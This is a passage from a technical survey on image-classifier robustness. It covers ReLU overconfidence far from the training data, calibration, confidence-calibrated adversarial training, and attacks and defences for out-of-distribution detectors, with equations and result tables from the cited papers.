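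Adversarial training did stand out on one type of natural test, made from video. For each chosen frame, Taori and colleagues counted a network as correct only if it also got the nearby frames right, up to ten on either side. This is close to an evasion test because it takes the worst result among many small changes, though the changes come from a moving camera rather than an attacker. The effective robustness of adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. But their relative robustness was negative, with adversarially trained ResNet-50s scoring 8.5 points lower than the ordinary one on the first collection and 0.7 lower on the second. They lost less accuracy when the nearby frames counted too, but their accuracy on the chosen frames alone was so much lower that the ordinary network still scored higher.

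Training with smaller perturbations avoids most of that loss of accuracy but doesn't produce a gain. Kireev and colleagues tested their best ImageNet networks on two other collections. ImageNet-A contains real photographs that an earlier network had misclassified, and ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the objects. On ImageNet-A, accuracy was 5.9% with ordinary training, 5.0% with L∞ training and 5.5% with L2 training. On ImageNet-R, it was 33.2% for all three.

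Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that improved effective robustness on several of Taori and colleagues' natural tests. Networks trained on hundreds of millions of extra images gained only one to two points, and some with just as much data gained nothing. In 2021, Alec Radford and colleagues achieved a larger improvement by training networks to match a very large collection of images with their captions. As Kireev and colleagues note, this substantially improved robustness to several kinds of shift, including the standard corruptions, without training on attacks.

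## High confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a very common kind, give one class almost 100% confidence when an input moves far enough from the training data in almost any direction. The corrupted and newly collected photographs in the previous section still had a correct label, but an input far from all training data may be meaningless. A network should give every class about the same probability for such an input, which for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 means a confidence near 0.1.

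Networks are also overconfident about familiar photographs, but that problem has a different cause and is much easier to fix. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked photographs, changes its confidence on ordinary ones. Hein and colleagues adapted the method to lower confidence on noise.

### A ReLU network is made of linear pieces

Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants. Between layers, the network applies the function ReLU(*t*) = max(0, *t*), which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones alone. So at any given input, each unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with its value unchanged. As long as the same units stay on, the whole network only multiplies and adds, and its logits are

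$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

for some matrix *V* and vector *a*. The inputs that turn on the same units form a region with flat sides, and *V* and *a* change only when the input crosses into another region. A network has finitely many units, so it has finitely many regions, and some of them must extend to infinity.

The same is true of networks with convolutional layers, residual layers, and average or max pooling. The theorem doesn't cover vision transformers, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear.

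More training data of the same kind would not change how the outermost regions behave. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) illustrates this with small ReLU networks fitted to the curve *x*² between −3 and 3. Extra data points cut the error by almost a factor of ten but barely changed the number of linear pieces, because training only moved the joins between pieces to better places. Beyond the data, nothing makes the network bend again, so the last piece on each side continues in a straight line forever.

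### The theorem and its proof

Take an input *x* and multiply all its values by a factor α. The theorem says that for almost every *x* there is a class *k* whose probability approaches 1 as α grows:

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

The only condition is that no region's matrix *V* has two identical rows. Identical rows would keep the difference between two logits constant throughout a region, which is very unlikely in a normally trained network.

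For example, a network might have a single input value, *x*, and two logits, 2*x* and −*x*. The gap between the logits is 3*x*, so the confidence for positive *x* is 1/(1 + e<sup>−3*x*</sup>). This rises from 0.95 at *x* = 1 to above 0.999 at *x* = 3, even if no training input was greater than 1.

The proof for larger networks first shows that the scaled input eventually stays in one region. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one cannot return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line can change regions only finitely many times.

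In that last region, the logit of class *r* is α(*v<sub>r</sub>* · *x*) + *a<sub>r</sub>*, where *v<sub>r</sub>* is a row of *V*. Each logit is a straight line in α. If *k* is the class with the steepest upward slope, its probability is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{r\neq k} e^{\alpha (v_r - v_k)\cdot x \,+\, a_r - a_k}}$$

Because *v<sub>r</sub>* · *x* is smaller than *v<sub>k</sub>* · *x* for every other class *r*, all the exponents fall towards minus infinity, so the sum approaches 0 and the probability approaches 1. Two classes can tie for the steepest slope only on a set of inputs with zero volume, which is why the theorem applies to "almost every" input.

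### Why adjusting the outputs cannot help

Overconfidence is often reduced with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a number *T* before the softmax. In the example, the gap becomes 3*x*/*T*. With *T* = 10, the confidence at *x* = 1 falls from 0.95 to 0.57, but it reaches 0.95 again at *x* = 10 and exceeds 0.999 at *x* = 30. With a larger *T*, the confidence still approaches 1, but at larger values of *x*. Refusing to answer when confidence is low doesn't help either, since the confidence on these inputs is high.

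Hein and colleagues conclude that no method that looks only at the network's outputs can identify inputs far from the training data. This limits proposals such as *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025), which flags a prediction as unreliable when its softmax output lies far from where correct predictions cluster. The check worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but an input far enough from the training data gets a probability of almost exactly 1 for one class, just as an easy, familiar photograph does.

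Some classifiers avoid the problem by design. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink as the input moves away from particular training points. Far from all of these points, every logit is close to zero, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded and an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. To test whether the effect matters within those bounds, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by larger and larger factors until a CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 8.1, which pushes most pixel values well past the maximum. They then moved every out-of-range value back to the nearest permitted one, and the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images.

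### Training for low confidence on noise

Since scaling the outputs can't solve the problem, Hein and colleagues changed the training. They made noise images by shuffling the pixels of training photographs or drawing every pixel at random, then blurred them and stretched their contrast. Half of each training batch was photographs, with the usual loss. The other half was noise images, on which the network was penalised for any confidence above the minimum. They call this method confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA).

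Their second method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), applies the penalty at the worst point near each noise image *z*. The full loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} L(\theta,x_i,y_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty\le \epsilon}\;\max_k\, \log p_k(u)\Big]$$

CEDA uses the same formula with *u* fixed at *z*. ACET finds *u* with 40 steps of PGD, so it is adversarial training that perturbs noise instead of photographs and penalizes confidence instead of error. The perturbation limit ε is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the usual 8/255, but noise altered by that much still looks nothing like a photograph.

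The table gives the results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC rows show how well confidence separates ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs from the other inputs.

| Test | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence on noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Mean confidence on adversarially altered noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| AUROC, house numbers | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-100 images | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
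| AUROC, classrooms | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.858 |
| AUROC, adversarial examples | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.512 |

CEDA and ACET both bring confidence on plain noise down to 0.100, the lowest value possible with ten classes. CEDA fails almost completely when an attacker can alter the noise, much as training on random noise leaves a CIFAR-10 network vulnerable to evasion attacks. ACET remains effective against 200 steps of PGD, five times as many as in training. Neither method lowers the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

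The benefit doesn't extend far beyond noise. Both methods help with house numbers, but on CIFAR-100, a set of similar small photographs in 100 other classes, AUROC stays near 0.85. Hein and colleagues found it harder to lower confidence on images whose structure resembles the training data.

The last row covers evasion. The plain network's AUROC of 0.034 means that it was almost always *more* confident about an attacked photograph than a clean one. ACET raised the AUROC to 0.512, which is no better than guessing, but it also lowered mean confidence on attacked photographs from 1.000 to 0.633 without training on any. With ACET, the AUROC rose from 0.004 to 0.778 for networks trained to read house numbers, but reached only 0.267 for CIFAR-100 networks.

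The theorem also applies to networks trained with ACET. ACET raised the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but didn't change it on CIFAR-100. When out-of-range values were moved back into range, the CIFAR-10 network was overconfident on only 3.4% of images, but the house-number network was still overconfident on half of them.

Stronger attacks have also made ACET look weaker. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, retrained it with varied photographs instead of noise and attacked it from many starting points. Its AUROC on smooth noise fell from 0.999 to 0.402 with a budget of only 0.01. The different training may explain part of the drop, but the original figure of 0.112 is best read as the result of one particular attack.

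### Networks with a proven limit on confidence

*Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) introduced the first ReLU-based classifier with provably low confidence far from the training data. Alongside the classifier, Meinke and Hein fit two models of how likely an image is, one for the familiar photographs and one for a large, varied collection of other images. Each model is a sum of Gaussian bumps. The final output is a weighted average of the classifier's probabilities and equal probabilities for all classes. The equal probabilities get more weight when the image fits the second model better than the first.

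Meinke and Hein make the bumps of the second model wider than those of the first. A wide bump fades more slowly with distance than a narrow one, so far from all the data the second model always gives the higher density and the confidence approaches 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes. The error rate on CIFAR-10 was 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for an ordinary network. But Gaussian bumps are a crude description of photographs, and the method gives no useful guarantee for unfamiliar photographs that resemble the training set.

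Meinke and colleagues later replaced the bumps with a second, small ReLU network. It computes a familiarity score *g*(*x*), which a logistic function turns into a probability *p*<sub>in</sub> that the image is familiar. The combined prediction is

$$p(y\mid x) = p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(y\mid x,\text{in}) + \big(1-p_{\text{in}}(x)\big)\frac{1}{K}$$

Meinke and colleagues require all the weights in the last layer of the second network to be negative, and the units feeding that layer have outputs of zero or more. The proof assumes that at least one of these outputs keeps growing as the input moves outwards, which was true in every case they checked. The negative weights then send *g* towards minus infinity, and *p*<sub>in</sub> falls to zero. So the same straight-line growth that makes an ordinary ReLU network overconfident makes this one uncertain. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.99%, against 95.01%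 for a plain network. The second network also limits how far an attacker can raise the confidence on an unfamiliar photograph.

A cheaper approach keeps the trained network and changes how it computes its confidence. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, treat the weights of the last layer as uncertain, with a Gaussian distribution around their trained values. For two classes, the logit becomes approximately

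$$z(x) = \frac{\mu\cdot\phi(x)}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi(x)^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi(x)}}$$

Here φ(*x*) is the input to the last layer, μ is the trained weights and Σ is their covariance. Far from the data, the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate, so *z* levels off. In the earlier example, the gap of 3*x* corresponds to a single weight of 3. If that weight has a standard deviation of 3, the confidence is 0.80 at *x* = 1 and levels off at about 0.83 as *x* grows.

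The predicted labels don't change, and the network needs no retraining. But the limit, though below 1, may still be high, and the proof covers only two classes. More uncertainty in the weights lowers the limit but also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. In the example, confidence at *x* = 1 was 0.95 before the change.

### Overconfidence on familiar photographs

Networks can also be overconfident on test photographs from the same source as the training set, which the ReLU theorem does not predict. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that large modern networks are more overconfident than older, smaller ones. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer ResNet had an expected calibration error of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for the much older five-layer LeNet. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy.

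Guo and colleagues suggest that networks become overconfident late in training. Once a large network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident about them. In one run on CIFAR-100, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on test images rose. Deeper and wider networks tended to be more poorly calibrated, as did networks trained with batch normalization, which standardizes values inside the network, or with weaker penalties on large weights. The researchers don't claim to have proved that any of these factors is the cause.

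Temperature scaling, which is useless far from the data, works very well here. Guo and colleagues chose the temperature *T* that minimised the loss on 5,000 held-out images. This reduced the ResNet's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 4.6% to 0.8% on CIFAR-10. Dividing every logit by *T* leaves their order unchanged, so accuracy stays the same. For the photograph of a ship with logits of 6, 3, 2 and seven zeros, *T* = 2 would lower the confidence from 0.92 to 0.59, but the predicted label would still be "ship".

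Choosing the temperature on held-out images assumes that test images come from the same distribution. In a two-dimensional example by Kristiadi and colleagues, a network with its temperature chosen this way remained overconfident away from the data. In *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), an ordinary network labelled a rotated 8 from MNIST as "6" with 99.95% confidence. A network designed to handle sets of possible classes labelled it correctly, with 49.7% confidence. This single image illustrates the problem but is little evidence of how often the second network would do better.

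Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* that a network's predictions tend to be worse calibrated on images that are easy to attack, even when the images are clean. They then trained networks with less certain target labels for those images, which improved calibration, including on shifted data.

### Confidence after adversarial training

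If the easily attacked images are also the badly calibrated ones, adversarial training might fix both problems. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 robust networks from RobustBench with conventionally trained networks of the same designs. They measured overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong answers, and underconfidence as how far confidence fell below 1, on average, on right answers.

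The robust networks were consistently less overconfident, even on clean images. They weren't always better calibrated, because they were also less confident when they were right.

Grabinski and colleagues report an average calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for the ordinary networks and 0.19 for the robust ones. The first figure can't be a standard expected calibration error, because a network with about 95% accuracy would need an average confidence of around 0.3 to have an error that large, and these networks were highly confident. It is also far above the 3% to 5% that Guo and colleagues measured. The result on overconfidence doesn't depend on these figures, but they are poor evidence that adversarial training improves calibration. Kireev and colleagues' calibration results on corrupted images were mixed.

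The robust networks' confidence was most useful under PGD, the kind of gradient-based attack they had trained on, where it separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Ordinary networks under the same attack were more confident when they were wrong. On clean images, corrupted images and images altered by Square Attack, which tries random changes without using gradients, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in both groups. Grabinski and colleagues think the robust networks have overfitted to gradient-based attacks.

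A better way of shrinking the image between layers seemed to help, as did replacing ReLU with an activation function that the network learns. Both changes gave high confidence on right answers and low confidence on wrong ones, but only one of the 71 networks used an activation function other than ReLU.

In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) address underconfidence. They construct examples on which a network is less confident than it should be and add them to adversarial training, aiming to make the network both robust and well calibrated.

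Poor calibration can also make a network look more robust than it is. When a network's probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1, small changes to the input barely move them, so an attacker gets little guidance about which changes would help. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that some adversarial training methods produce overconfident networks of this kind, and that adjusting the temperature before the attack significantly reduced their measured robustness. Extreme underconfidence also made networks look more robust than they were, although the attacker had to search harder for a suitable temperature. Anyone testing a defence should therefore try several temperatures before calling it robust.

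### Training confidence to fall along the attack

Standard adversarial training teaches a network to be fully confident in the correct class everywhere inside the perturbation budget. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) suspect that this is why the protection ends so abruptly at the budget's edge, since high confidence can't sensibly be extended into regions without data. Assigning equal probability to every class, however, is reasonable almost anywhere outside the data.

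Their method, CCAT, therefore asks for less confidence the larger the attacker's change δ. The target is a mixture of the correct label and equal probabilities for all *K* classes:

$$\tilde y = \lambda\,\text{onehot}(y) + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\big)\Big)^{10}$$

The vector onehot(*y*) has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. For an unaltered photograph, λ is 1. When an alteration uses a tenth of the budget, λ is 0.35, which gives the correct class a target of 0.41 on CIFAR-10. At half the budget, λ is about 0.001 and the target is almost uniform. Half of each training batch consists of clean photographs. The attack used in training maximizes the highest confidence in any wrong class.

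Once trained, the network rejects inputs with low confidence, using a threshold that keeps 99% of the clean photographs it labels correctly. Stutz and colleagues also let ordinary and adversarially trained networks reject inputs this way, and measured the error rate among the inputs each network accepted. For each attacked image, they counted the worst result from up to seven attacks, many of them run repeatedly.

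| Error among accepted CIFAR-10 images | Ordinary | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7.4% | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| L∞ attack, ε = 0.03 (used in training) | 100.0% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| L∞ attack, ε = 0.06 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| L2 attack, ε = 2 | 100.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| L1 attack, ε = 24 | 100.0% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| Corrupted images (CIFAR-10-C) | 12.3% | 16.2% | 8.5% |

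CCAT was slightly worse than adversarial training against the attack used to train both, and almost as ineffective as adversarial training when the L∞ budget doubled. It did much better against L2 and L1 attacks, which were not used to train either. It also had the lowest error on corrupted images, though part of that gain may come from rejecting the hardest ones.

If two photographs of different classes lie within the budget of each other, adversarial training requires the network to be fully confident in both classes at the same point. CCAT avoids this conflict by requiring high confidence only very close to each photograph, which explains why it does better on clean photographs.

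CCAT also reduced confidence far from the training data. Stutz and colleagues started from random noise and used PGD to raise the network's confidence, as Hein and colleagues had done, but with a budget of 0.03. The ordinary network accepted 83.3% of the resulting images, the adversarially trained network accepted 75.0%, and CCAT accepted none, although it had never trained on noise. Training for low confidence around attacked photographs helped with noise much more than ACET's training on noise helped with attacked photographs.

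The evasion results are less certain than they look in the table, because CCAT is hard to attack well. On a set of house-number photographs, the strongest single attack run produced an error of 23.6%, but taking the most damaging of all 84 runs for each image raised it to 39.1%. For adversarial training, the corresponding figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Because combining runs made so much difference for CCAT, a better attack would probably find still more errors.

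## Attacks on detectors of unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector decides whether an input is similar enough to the training data for the network to classify it. Some detectors separate familiar from unfamiliar photographs almost perfectly. But once an attacker changes each colour value by up to 3% of its range, they rank the unfamiliar image as more familiar in nearly every pair of one familiar and one unfamiliar image. Adversarial training of the classifier protects a detector only partly. Training on attacked images of both kinds works best, but with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, even the best of these detectors rank about 30% of pairs wrongly on average when both images are attacked.

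### How detectors score an input

The simplest detector scores an image by the classifier's confidence, also called the maximum softmax probability. Mahalanobis scoring ignores the probabilities and looks at the network's features, the list of numbers that enters its last layer. The detector's builder calculates the average features μ<sub>*k*</sub> of each class *k* in the training data, and one covariance matrix Σ for the spread around those averages. An image with features *z* then gets the score

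$$\text{score}(x) = -\min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)$$

This score is the negative of the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured relative to the features' usual spread. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 3. An image 3 units from the average along the first feature has a squared distance of 9, while an image 3 units away along the second has a squared distance of 1.

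Outlier exposure changes the training instead of the score. The network also trains on images from other sources, with equal probabilities for all classes as the target, in the hope that it will be unsure about other unfamiliar images. This works very well without an attacker. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) measured an average AUROC of 0.985 for a CIFAR-10 network with outlier exposure, compared with 0.916 for an ordinary network's confidence.

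### Two ways to fool a detector

An attacker can make a detector reject a familiar image or accept an unfamiliar one. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a system that recognises road signs. If the attacker slightly alters a stop sign, the detector may reject it, so the system doesn't respond to the sign. If the attacker alters a mailbox, the detector may accept it, and the classifier may then label it a stop sign.

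Both attacks can use PGD, with the detector's score in place of the classification loss. Against a confidence-based detector, the attacker makes a familiar image look unfamiliar by moving the predicted probabilities closer to equal at each step, or makes an unfamiliar image look familiar by concentrating the probability on any one class. Against Mahalanobis scoring, the attacker backpropagates through the features and changes the image to move them away from every class average or towards the nearest one.

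The first attacks altered unfamiliar images so that detectors would miss them. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) tested two detectors that caught close to 85% of unaltered unfamiliar images, and found that they missed up to 99.8% of attacked ones. The same kind of attack worked on a commercial content-moderation service. ACET, the method that trains networks to have low confidence on attacked noise, defends only against attacks on unfamiliar inputs.

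Chen and colleagues also attacked familiar images. When they attacked both familiar and unfamiliar images with a budget of only 1/255, the AUROC of outlier exposure fell from 0.985 to 0.251.

### Detectors under the usual budget

In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) tested a wide range of detectors by using PGD to attack each detector's own score, with the usual budget of 8/255. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar ones from eight other datasets, including handwritten digits, birds, flowers, household objects and several collections of scenes. The results are averages over those eight datasets.

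| Detector (AUROC) | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Unfamiliar images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Vision transformer, confidence | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Adversarial training, confidence | 0.735 | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.174 |
| ALOE, confidence | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

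ALOE is a defence by Chen and colleagues, and ATD is one by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, who attacked ATD with 100 steps of PGD and the other detectors with only 10, so the comparison does not favour ATD.

An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector does worse than guessing. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar image, it usually rates the unfamiliar one as more familiar. At 0.000, it gets practically every pair wrong. Reversing the detector's answers would not help, because the vision transformer's AUROC on clean images would fall from 0.995 to 0.005, and the attacker could reverse the attack too.

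The last column is much lower than the two before it because AUROC compares the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images in pairs. Suppose a familiar image scores 0.9, an unfamiliar one scores 0.5, and the attacker can move any score by 0.3. Attacking only the familiar image lowers its score to 0.6, and attacking only the unfamiliar one raises its score to 0.8, so the familiar image still scores higher in both cases. If the attacker alters both, the unfamiliar image scores higher, at 0.8 against 0.6. No pixel has changed by more than the budget allows, but the gap between the scores has changed by twice as much as when only one image is attacked, which is why Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe the budget as effectively doubled.

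The relevant column depends on the application. Someone who wants to get a banned image past a filter has no reason to alter other people's photographs, so the column for attacks on unfamiliar images applies. The last column applies when the attacker controls everything the detector sees.

When both familiar and unfamiliar inputs were attacked, adversarial training raised the AUROC from almost zero to 0.174, still far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The adversarially trained network also scored only 0.735 without an attack. Its design differs from the vision transformer's, so adversarial training may not explain the whole gap between the two networks. However, adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues note that more accurate classifiers tend to make better detectors.

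### A robust classifier is not a robust detector

An attack on a classifier aims to change the label, while an attack on a detector aims to change whether the detector accepts the input. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a ship a probability of 0.92 for "ship", and a detector rejects images when the network's highest probability is low. An attack on the classifier might lower "ship" to 0.05 and raise "truck" to 0.90. The label is now wrong, but the detector accepts the image because the highest probability is still high. An attack on the detector might instead lower "ship" to 0.19 and raise each of the other nine classes to 0.09. The detector then rejects the image, even though the label is still right.

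Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared attacks on the classifier with attacks on the detector in OSAD, an earlier defence that combines adversarial training with layers that remove noise from the features. OSAD's developers had tested its detection of unfamiliar inputs by attacking the classifier, which made the detector look much more robust than it was. Under such an attack on the familiar images, OSAD had a detection AUROC of 0.813, but its classification accuracy was only 41.9%. When the attack targeted the detector, the AUROC fell to 0.544, while accuracy was 77.7%.

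Robust classifiers also give weaker protection when the attacker starts from an unfamiliar image. Sehwag and colleagues tried to make robustly trained classifiers output a chosen label, and succeeded up to four times as often from unfamiliar images as from familiar ones. Adversarial training controls the network's output only near its training images, so a small change to an unfamiliar image, such as one of a mailbox or a guitar, can still change the output sharply.

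OOD detectors also don't reliably catch attacks on the classifier. When Chen and colleagues set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images, the detectors rejected only 4% to 13% of images that PGD had altered, with a perturbation size of 1/255, to fool the classifier. Chen and colleagues consider acceptance the correct response, because a slightly altered ship is still a ship. Detectors of adversarial examples, by contrast, are built to reject such images.

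### Training on attacks from both sides

In a two-dimensional example, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, show what each kind of training attack contributes. Two squares in the middle of a plane represent two familiar classes, and two squares in opposite corners represent outliers. A border around each square marks how far an attacker can move its points. The borders leave enough room for a network to classify and detect every attacked point correctly. The researchers trained a small network in four ways:

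- **Outlier exposure without attacks:** The network handled every clean point correctly, but an attacker could push some points across the boundary between classes or the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar.
- **Attacks on the familiar points only:** The network labelled the familiar classes correctly throughout their borders, but accepted some attacked outliers as familiar.
- **Attacks on the outliers only:** It rejected attacked outliers, but attacks on familiar points still worked.
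- **Attacks on both:** It classified and detected every point correctly, including all the attacked ones.

ALOE applies the last approach to images. With *x* a familiar image, *u* an outlier and *S* the set of permitted changes, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L_{\text{equal}}(\theta,u+\delta)\Big]$$

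The first term is ordinary adversarial training. In the second, *L*<sub>equal</sub> measures how far the output is from equal probabilities, so this term penalizes confident outputs on outliers, even under attack.

Chen and colleagues also tested the parts of ALOE separately on CIFAR-10, attacking both familiar and unfamiliar inputs with a budget of 1/255. Adversarial training on familiar images alone gave an AUROC of 0.667. Adding unattacked outliers raised it to 0.784, and attacking those outliers during training raised it to 0.913. This ranking matches the two-dimensional example. But the usual budget is 8/255, at which ALOE's AUROC was only 0.287 in Azizmalayeri and colleagues' test.

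When familiar and unfamiliar inputs are closer together, robustness to altered familiar inputs can conflict with robustness to altered unfamiliar ones. In a two-dimensional example constructed by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, attacking the outliers during training pulled the boundary tightly around the familiar points. This protected against altered outliers, but smaller changes could then push familiar points across the boundary.

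### Robust features and generated outliers

ATD, short for adversarially trained discriminator, uses the features from an adversarially trained classifier with its last layer removed. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the features of familiar images from those of outliers. Some outliers are real photographs of food. For the others, a third network, the generator, learns to produce features that the discriminator classifies as familiar. These generated features already work like attacks, so during training PGD attacks only the real images, both familiar and unfamiliar.

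Most of ATD's robustness seems to depend on the classifier it starts from. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues used features from an ordinary classifier instead, AUROC with both familiar and unfamiliar inputs attacked fell from 0.693 to 0.029. When they kept the robust features but trained the discriminator without attacks, it fell only to 0.511. So robustness trained for classification transfers to detection if the detector can learn from outliers how to use the features.

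### Which outliers to train on

Nobody can train a detector on every kind of unfamiliar image, so the choice of training outliers matters. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) argue in *RODEO* that these outliers should be varied and close to the familiar data without belonging to it.

They give a simple model to explain closeness. Familiar inputs form a Gaussian cloud around the origin with a standard deviation of 1. The outliers used in training form a similar cloud at distance *b*, and those met in testing form one at distance *a* in the same direction. The best robust classifier puts its boundary halfway to the training outliers, at *b*/2. If the attacker can move each input by ε, the shares of wrong answers are

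$$1-\Phi\Big(\frac{b}{2}-\varepsilon\Big)\ \text{for familiar inputs},\qquad 1-\Phi\Big(a-\frac{b}{2}-\varepsilon\Big)\ \text{for test outliers}$$

With *a* = 4, *b* = 4 and ε = 0.5, both error rates are 6.7%. If the training outliers are further away, at *b* = 6, the boundary moves from 2 to 3. Errors on familiar inputs fall to 0.6%, but the detector misses 31% of the test outliers.

Variety among the training outliers matters because a single cluster gives no protection against outliers in other directions. If the test outliers lie on the opposite side of the origin, the classifier classifies them all as familiar. Training outliers spread over a whole sphere around the familiar data would solve this.

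To generate such outliers, RODEO first finds words close in meaning to each class name, such as "nail" for "screw", and adds descriptions of defects, such as "broken screw". It then adds noise to a familiar photograph, and a diffusion model removes the noise while steering the picture towards one of these words or descriptions. A filter discards results that still look like the original class. Finally, the network trains adversarially on the familiar classes plus one extra class for the generated images.

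Mirzaei and colleagues compared sources of outliers in a task where one class of a dataset is familiar and the rest are unfamiliar. When both familiar and unfamiliar inputs were attacked, a CIFAR-10 detector scored 0.152 with Gaussian noise as its outliers, 0.693 with ImageNet photographs and 0.702 with RODEO's generated images. For MNIST digits, the scores were 0.116, 0.428 and 0.946. ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as generated images for CIFAR-10, which also consists of photographs, but much worse for digits, which don't resemble photographs.

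The pattern was similar when whole datasets were unfamiliar. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and both familiar and unfamiliar inputs attacked at 8/255, RODEO and ATD scored almost the same (0.695 and 0.691). With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, RODEO scored 0.647 and ATD 0.548.

### Seven methods under the same attack

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because each paper uses its own networks, outliers and unfamiliar datasets. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore retrained six earlier methods alongside their own, HALO, using the same ResNet-18 design and the same training outliers for the methods that need them. They tested each method on CIFAR-10 against six unfamiliar datasets, attacking with 40 steps of PGD at 8/255.

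HALO trains on attacked familiar images and attacked outliers, as ALOE does, but it separates two goals that ALOE combines. One part of the loss penalizes wrong outputs on the clean image, and another penalizes changes in the output under attack. A further term discourages resistance to image changes much larger than the budget, because that extra resistance lowers accuracy on clean images.

The table gives averages over the unfamiliar datasets. TRADES is a form of adversarial training for classifiers and uses no outliers. ATOM trains on attacked outliers but not on attacked familiar images.

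| Method (AUROC) | No attack | Familiar attacked | Unfamiliar attacked | Both attacked | Both attacked, without MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.966 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| ATOM | 0.967 | 0.095 | 0.646 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| TRADES | 0.720 | 0.576 | 0.605 | 0.461 | 0.486 |
| ALOE | 0.765 | 0.531 | 0.590 | 0.359 | 0.348 |
| OSAD | 0.791 | 0.572 | 0.622 | 0.396 | 0.393 |
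| ATD | 0.880 | 0.661 | 0.723 | 0.489 | 0.396 |
| HALO | 0.911 | 0.778 | 0.796 | 0.618 | 0.588 |

ATOM's results confirm that robustness to attacks on one side gives almost no robustness to attacks on the other. TRADES fits the two-dimensional example less well. It never trained on outliers, yet it did better than ALOE and almost as well as ATD when both sides were attacked. ALOE trains only on attacked images while TRADES also trains on clean ones, so outliers are not the only difference. Still, the result suggests that adversarial training for classification can protect a detector more than Azizmalayeri and colleagues' figure of 0.174 implied.

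ATD's average depends heavily on MNIST, where it scored 0.955 when both familiar and unfamiliar inputs were attacked. On the other five datasets it averaged 0.396, lower than TRADES. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suspect that ATD's discriminator overfitted to MNIST's simple images.

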